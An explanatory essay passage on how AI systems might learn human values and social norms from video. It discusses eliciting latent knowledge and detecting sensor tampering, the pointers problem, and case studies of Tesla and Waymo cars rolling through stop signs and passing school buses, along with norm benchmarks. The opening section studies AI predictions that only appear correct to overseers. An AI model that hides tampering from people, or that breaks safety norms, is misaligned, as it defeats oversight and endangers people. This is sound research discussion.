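Simple readouts have recovered depth and the positions of objects from video models' features, but the encoder that Mootz and colleagues tested had largely left out a block in plain view. All these readouts also learned from correct labels, which nobody has for tampering that people can't detect. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* says there are no "surefire ways" to understand what trained systems believe. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the diamond report, aims to distinguish a prediction that the diamond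 will stay from one that it will only appear to stay. It proposes looking for something unusual in how the model arrives at an ordinary-looking prediction, which would not require a full translation into human terms.

### The pointers problem

The diamond example at least concerns a fact that people can state. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, describes a more basic difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. He imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. A genocide is taking place in some of the worlds, but few pictures show it. If he ranks pictures of mass graves on the news low, the AI may learn that he prefers genocides that go unreported.

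Wentworth wants other people to be happy, including strangers he will never meet, and not just to look happy to him. Happiness is a latent variable, something a person infers and no camera records. The person's values are then a function $u(h)$, where $h$ stands for the things in that person's own model of the world. A machine trained on video has different variables, $m$, such as the numbers in V-JEPA 2's representations. To act on the person's values, it needs a translation $f$ and must maximize

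$$u(f(m))$$

The pointers problem is how to determine which translation of a person's values into a machine's model of the world is correct, and whether a correct one exists. Someone may care about the happiness of ghosts, for example, but an accurate model of the world contains no ghosts. A machine that plans with the person's model inherits its errors, but if it plans with its own model, the person's values may not refer to anything in it.

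Asking people to rank actions instead of pictures doesn't solve this, because they can't foresee everything an action will cause. Wentworth notes that someone from before modern science might not have the concepts to think about genetic engineering.

In a reply to the post, the researcher Abram Demski argued against imposing a translation from outside. When a concept turns out to refer to nothing, people have preferences about what should replace it, and they have long experience of revising their ideas. A machine could try to learn which revisions they would endorse. This seems right, but the machine would then have one more thing to learn from people, and their answers would again depend on what they can see and understand.

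### Do models converge on human concepts?

Wentworth also gives a reason for optimism. Trees are a recurring pattern, and examining one tells an observer something about the others, so even an alien or an AI with a very different model of the world could find the pattern useful. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which he discussed on the podcast AXRP (2022), extends this idea to many of the concepts people use. If it holds, a good video model should already contain something close to "mug" and "person", and a few labelled examples might be enough to locate them.

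Experiments have barely tested this hypothesis for the concepts that matter here. In Tien and colleagues' itch task, the reward network had all the low-level information it needed to detect a scratch, but it learned a useful reward only after the researchers added an explicit "scratched" signal. That network was small and saw only one task, so the result is weak evidence about models trained on a million hours of video. The hypothesis is also more plausible for mugs than for ownership, because a mug can change owners without looking any different.

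Even if models converge on human concepts, the reporter could learn the wrong one. A model trained on video of people may represent both where the diamond is and what someone watching would believe, because both help predict what people do next. Labels from people who see only the video fit either concept.

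## How can a system learn social norms from video?

Who owns a mug depends on shared rules about who may take what, and a camera does not record those rules. Video of people mixes what they usually do, what they want, and what they think one ought to do, and a robot should distinguish the three.

One driver usually slows to walking pace and rolls through the stop sign on an empty street because she wants to get home. She still thinks drivers ought to stop, and might shout at one who didn't outside her children's school. Video of her driving shows only that she rolls through. A network trained to predict that video learns her habit, and inverse reinforcement learning might also infer that she wants to save time, but neither recovers the rule she would apply to other people.

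### Why frequency is a poor guide

A model trained on video learns how likely an action is, which is a different matter from whether people allow it.

| | Common on video | Rare on video |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Waiting at a red light | Watering a plant from a teapot |
| Not allowed | Rolling through a stop sign | Eating from a stranger's plate |

A robot that copies common behaviour will roll through stop signs, as many drivers do. Avoiding rare behaviour instead would make it refuse harmless acts, such as using a teapot, that seldom appear in its training videos. The norm against taking food from a stranger's plate is the hardest of these to learn. People follow it so reliably that even a huge collection of restaurant videos may not contain a single breach, or a diner's angry reaction to one. The model therefore gives taking the food and using the teapot the same low probability, and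 nothing in the video shows that only taking the food is wrong.

A network trained to copy filmed drivers may not learn to stop fully at stop signs if few of those drivers do. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who led Tesla's Autopilot software team, said only 0.5% of people actually stop at them. If Tesla's own figure is right, 1,000 filmed approaches contain 5 full stops. Suppose the other 995 cars cross the line at 4 mph. A network that minimizes the squared error in speed would learn to cross at the average, 3.98 mph. To give full stops half the weight in training, engineers would have to count each one 199 times.

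They could also keep only the clips in which drivers stop fully, but this can go wrong too, because many drivers do so only when a car or a pedestrian is in the way. A network trained on those clips might learn to stop for traffic instead of for the sign, and roll through empty junctions.

### Stop signs, programmed and learned

Engineers wrote Tesla's first rolling stops into the software; the car did not learn them from video. In October 2020 the company gave early testers of its Full Self-Driving software (FSD) a function that let the car roll through an all-way stop. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, lists seven conditions, and the car stopped completely unless all of them were met. The function had to be enabled in the settings, the junction had to be an all-way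 stop, and the car had to be moving at less than 5.6 mph. Visibility had to be good, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The software also had to detect no relevant moving cars nearby, and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists.

After two meetings with the regulator in January 2022, Tesla decided to disable the function in 53,822 cars. It knew of no crashes. A second recall followed in February 2023, and the summary from NHTSA (2024) again includes cars failing to stop completely before entering junctions with stop signs.

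By then Tesla was moving from written rules to learning, as Walter Isaacson describes in his biography of Elon Musk (quoted in Greenspun, 2023). The older software identified things such as lane markings and traffic lights and applied rules to them, such as stopping at a red light. The new network chose a path from examples of what human drivers had done, and by early 2023 it had analysed 10 million frames from customers' cars. Tesla used only some of the driving video it had. Human labellers graded the videos, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do", so people's judgement of good driving entered through the choice of clips. But passengers also give five stars for a quick, smooth ride, and few would lower a driver's rating for rolling through a stop sign.

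When Musk showed version 12 of FSD in a live stream in August 2023, he said it had no line of code for stopping at stop signs. At one junction the car slowed down, drove over the painted line and carried on. According to Kothari, Musk also said that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. If so, the norm came from the regulator, and the version he showed still hadn't learned it properly. Tesla switched highway driving to a fully learned network at the end of September 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

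Teslarati quotes Elluswamy as later making a broader claim, that training on human data gives robots values "aligned with what humans value". One of his examples is whether to drive around a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. Imitation probably helps there, since nobody could write a rule for every such case. But his figure about stop signs counts against the general claim, because in that case Tesla had to train the system away from what people do.

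Regulators are still examining how FSD treats traffic law. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation, citing 18 complaints and one media report about the cars' behavior at red lights, including failures to stop fully or stay stopped. The investigation also covers lane changes into oncoming traffic. A year later, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the agency began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. A network could easily learn that habit from human drivers, but the speeding is only alleged, and nobody has established that training on human driving caused it.

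### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis began driving on too early after stopping for such buses. Their mistake shows how a learned or revised prediction can make a car break a norm that engineers have already built in, although Waymo's cars rely on more than cameras and so don't learn only from video.

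Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public and school buses. This design had caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstacle to the bus, and the car drove off to clear the way. The report does not state whether the new prediction method was a trained network.

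Both norms are sensible, but the software ranked them in the wrong order. Waymo's fix gave priority to staying stopped, and the company installed it in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles. It asked Waymo to stop operating during student pickup and drop-off, according to a message to the company from Topka, who heads the regulator's defects office. In one case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

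The violations continued after the fix. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board, describes what happened in Austin on 12 January 2026:

1. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students.
2. Three ordinary cars passed the bus in the lane next to it.
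3. The Waymo sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: was this a school bus with active signals?
4. Another ordinary car passed.
5. The worker answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with its stop arms still out.
6. The car behind the Waymo followed it.

Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers. A network trained to predict traffic from scenes like this would learn that cars pass stopped school buses. The Waymo had done better than the traffic around it until a person gave it the wrong answer, so this violation had a different immediate cause from the ones in the recall report.

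On 9 November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is some evidence of improvement, though the period includes the summer holidays.

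Waymo has also been moving away from its very cautious driving style. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, describes cars that make illegal U-turns and accelerate hard as soon as a light turns green. Insurance Business' *Robotaxi hooligans* mentions San Francisco residents who have seen them make rolling stops. Waymo maintains that its software is still meant to follow the law, but says it had to make the cars "confidently assertive" to expand in the city. This argument has some merit, because a car that waits for everybody holds up traffic and other drivers resent it. Following an unwritten norm can therefore mean breaking a written one, and somebody has to decide when a car may do so.

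### Can models recognise a norm when they see one?

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test on video. This benchmark has 1,853 questions about 1,077 first-person clips from Ego4D. For each clip, a model gets five possible next actions and has to pick the most appropriate one and the best reason for it. In a third task, the model picks every action that would be acceptable.

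The researchers favoured clips of situations where norms conflict. In one, a hiking partner is stuck in mud. Keeping a distance would be safe and stepping straight in would be helpful, but the right answer is to get to dry ground first. A vision-language model proposed the actions and reasons. The researchers then removed questions that models could answer without the video, and two people checked each remaining question.

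| | Right action and right reason |
|---|---|
| Same option every time | 25.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, question only | 22.1% |
| o3-mini, written description of the scene | 41.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, video | 53.7% |
| People | 92.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, and most models scored below 40%. Rezaei and colleagues examined the models' written reasoning on 100 tasks and found that more than 70% of the errors were about norms, while less than a quarter came from misperception. In models with better overall scores, a larger share of the mistakes came from prioritizing the wrong norm, as Waymo's software did.

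The gap between people and models is real but probably somewhat inflated. The benchmark kept only questions on which two people agreed or the researchers settled the disagreement, so the high human score partly reflects how the questions were chosen. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have come out since. All of them had learned from large amounts of text. A model trained only on video could not take the test because it cannot read the questions.

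When the researchers gave a model similar, already solved examples to consult, its performance rose by 10% on unseen questions from the benchmark and nearly doubled on videos of robots. The models could evidently use information about norms when they were given it.

### Distance and courtesy

Social navigation, the study of how robots should move among people, deals with norms that few people put into words, such as how close to pass a stranger. One approach is to learn them from recordings of pedestrians. In 2016 Henrik Kretzschmar and colleagues at the University of Freiburg did this with a maximum-entropy model whose features included people's speed, their distance from one another and the side on which they pass.

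Video shows the distances people keep, which aren't always the distances they think proper. In a crowded station, for example, people pass half a metre apart because there is no room for more. A robot trained mostly on video from that station may learn to accept half a metre and pass that close to a patient in an empty hospital corridor to save two steps. Engineers can add crowding as a feature if they realize it matters.

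In 2017, Yu Fan Chen and colleagues at MIT instead had a robot learn to move among simulated pedestrians, with a written penalty for breaking the convention about which side to pass on. They argued that it is hard to specify exactly how people walk but much easier to specify what a robot should not do. A written penalty is also easy to change. An engineer can reverse one term for a country where people pass on the other side, whereas a system that learned the side from recordings needs new ones.

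### Learning a norm as a norm

People who break a norm sometimes get a reaction, and video can show it. A system could train a classifier on clips of reproach, such as a frown, a telling-off or a parking ticket, and subtract its output from the reward for the task:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,D$$

Here $D$ is the predicted chance that onlookers would disapprove, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to disapproval. Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues tried something similar with simulated agents in 2021. Every agent could see all the punishments in its group, learned to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved, and had a motive to punish what the group punished. The agents developed shared norms.

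In real video, reproach is an incomplete signal of norm breaches. If witnesses object to one breach in 50, 200 filmed breaches contain about four objections, and a norm that everyone follows produces none. People can also object to correct behavior. A driver who stops fully at an empty junction may get a honk from the car behind, so a classifier trained on honks would learn to label stopping as a breach. School buses offer cleaner data. According to the NTSB, the Austin bus carried cameras that record vehicles failing to stop, so the breach is already identified in that footage.

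Machines may also escape penalties that people get. 6abc's *Waymo driverless car pulled over in northern California for making illegal U-turn* (2025) reports that police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo in September 2025 but issued no citation because it had no driver. A state law was due to change this in July 2026. If a company trained its cars using the citations they received, that U-turn would have counted as acceptable driving.

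A system can also infer a rule from the behaviour of several people who want different things. Suppose eight people heading to different places all walk around a lawn, though crossing it would be shorter. If each had a 30% chance of going around for reasons of their own, the chance that all eight would do so is $0.3^8$, or about 1 in 15,000. If there is a rule that 95% of people obey, the chance is $0.95^8$, or 66%. The behaviour is about 10,000 times more likely with the rule than without it, so it is evidence that the rule exists. In 2024 Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan built simulated agents on this principle. Each newcomer assumed that the others shared some set of rules and inferred those rules from their behaviour.

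The calculation leaves out explanations that affect all eight people at once, such as the possibility that the grass is wet. Watching another hundred walkers wouldn't show whether they are obeying a rule or keeping their shoes dry, but seeing one parent call a child off the lawn on a dry day probably would.

Explicit instruction is the most efficient source. A driver's handbook gives the rule about stop signs in one sentence, and the rule stays correct even if few people obey it. A sentence can also cover the stranger's plate. Dupoux and colleagues point out that a toddler with a new toy may explore it, copy another child or follow what a caretaker tells them, depending on the situation, while AI training usually keeps these ways of learning separate. But instructions seldom cover every conflict between rules. Waymo's engineers had specified both stopping for school buses and not blocking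 them, but they still had to specify which comes first.

Children can learn a norm from very little evidence. In 2016 the psychologist Marco Schmidt and colleagues reported that three-year-olds could watch an adult do something once, on purpose, with no sign that it was a rule, and still treat it as the way one ought to do it, even objecting when someone else did it differently. Tesla's path-choosing network, by contrast, did not work well until it had trained on at least a million clips, according to Isaacson. Driving is a much harder task, so the numbers are not really comparable. More importantly, the children were already inclined to see rules in what people do, and a network trained to predict video has no such inclination.

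That readiness also produces false rules, which adults then correct. A robot with the same readiness might see one family eat their salad last and tell the next family that it's wrong to eat salad first.

### Customs in the wrong place

A norm that a system has learned correctly in one place can be wrong in another. Musk said in 2023 that Tesla was testing version 12 in New Zealand, Thailand, Norway and Japan. People drive on the left in three of those countries, and any clip of traffic shows which side they use. Other differences are harder to see. Britain has no law that makes drivers stop for a school bus, so British video shows careful, law-abiding people driving past one. A network trained on that video could do the same in Texas while driving as skillfully as before, which would be misgeneralization.

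Personal space also varies, and Rezaei and colleagues define it as depending on cultural and situational expectations. Their clips come from many cultures, but two validators decided what was appropriate in each clip. People from the place in the video might have chosen differently. A higher score on such a benchmark could therefore mean closer agreement with the validators' customs.

Exceptions cause similar trouble within one country. In Texas, drivers need not stop for a school bus on the other side of a physically divided road. If most of the training clips came from divided roads, a network could learn that oncoming traffic may pass a stopped school bus on any road. East Oltorf Street, where the Waymo passed the bus in January, is undivided, so passing was illegal there. Engineers can add clips of both kinds of road, much as moving the coin helped in CoinRun, but they first have to know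 that the divider matters.

### Are norms just a kind of preference?

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues against treating a norm as one more thing that people want. A list of preferences records that someone ranks one thing above another, but not why, so it doesn't distinguish honesty from a passing fad, or ambition from social pressure. When two groups disagree about free speech, each can give reasons and answer the other's, but a model of their preferences contains only two opposite rankings, as if they differed in taste. It would also represent the change from accepting slavery to rejecting it as an arbitrary shift.

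An invented example shows why watching individual choices isn't enough. Six drivers use the same junction. Each gains 1 point by rolling through and loses 0.3 points for every other driver who does the same.

| | Each driver's total |
|---|---|
| All six roll through | 1 − 5 × 0.3 = −0.5 |
| All six stop | 0 |

Each of the six drivers is better off rolling through the junction, whatever the others do, so they all roll through. They would all prefer that everyone stopped, but in the video they appear to prefer rolling stops. A norm can lead them all to stop by giving each driver a reason that doesn't depend on saving time.

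A defender of preferences can reply that the table contains only preferences, and that the mistake was to infer them from single choices instead of asking the drivers how they want the whole junction to work. Economists and philosophers have proposed many such corrections, such as counting only the choices people would make with full information. Edelman and colleagues answer that someone still has to decide what counts as full information, or which choices to exclude as addiction, and that preferences alone can't settle this. They accept that preference models could encode people's reasons by using an impractically large set of states. So their case is mainly that preferences are a bad format for norms, and it is weaker as an argument that norms can't be translated into preferences. They also acknowledge that their own alternative, structured models of values and norms, is still mostly theoretical.

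The format matters for a robot that has to act among people. Tesla intended its rolling stop for junctions with nobody nearby. A planner that added up the preferences of the people it detected would have no reason to stop there. The recall report cites the risk of collision, which a preference for safety can account for. But a neighbour watching from a window could also complain that everyone else has to stop, even if she was in no danger and lost no time. To respond to her complaint, the system would need to represent the stop sign as a rule that applies to its own car too.
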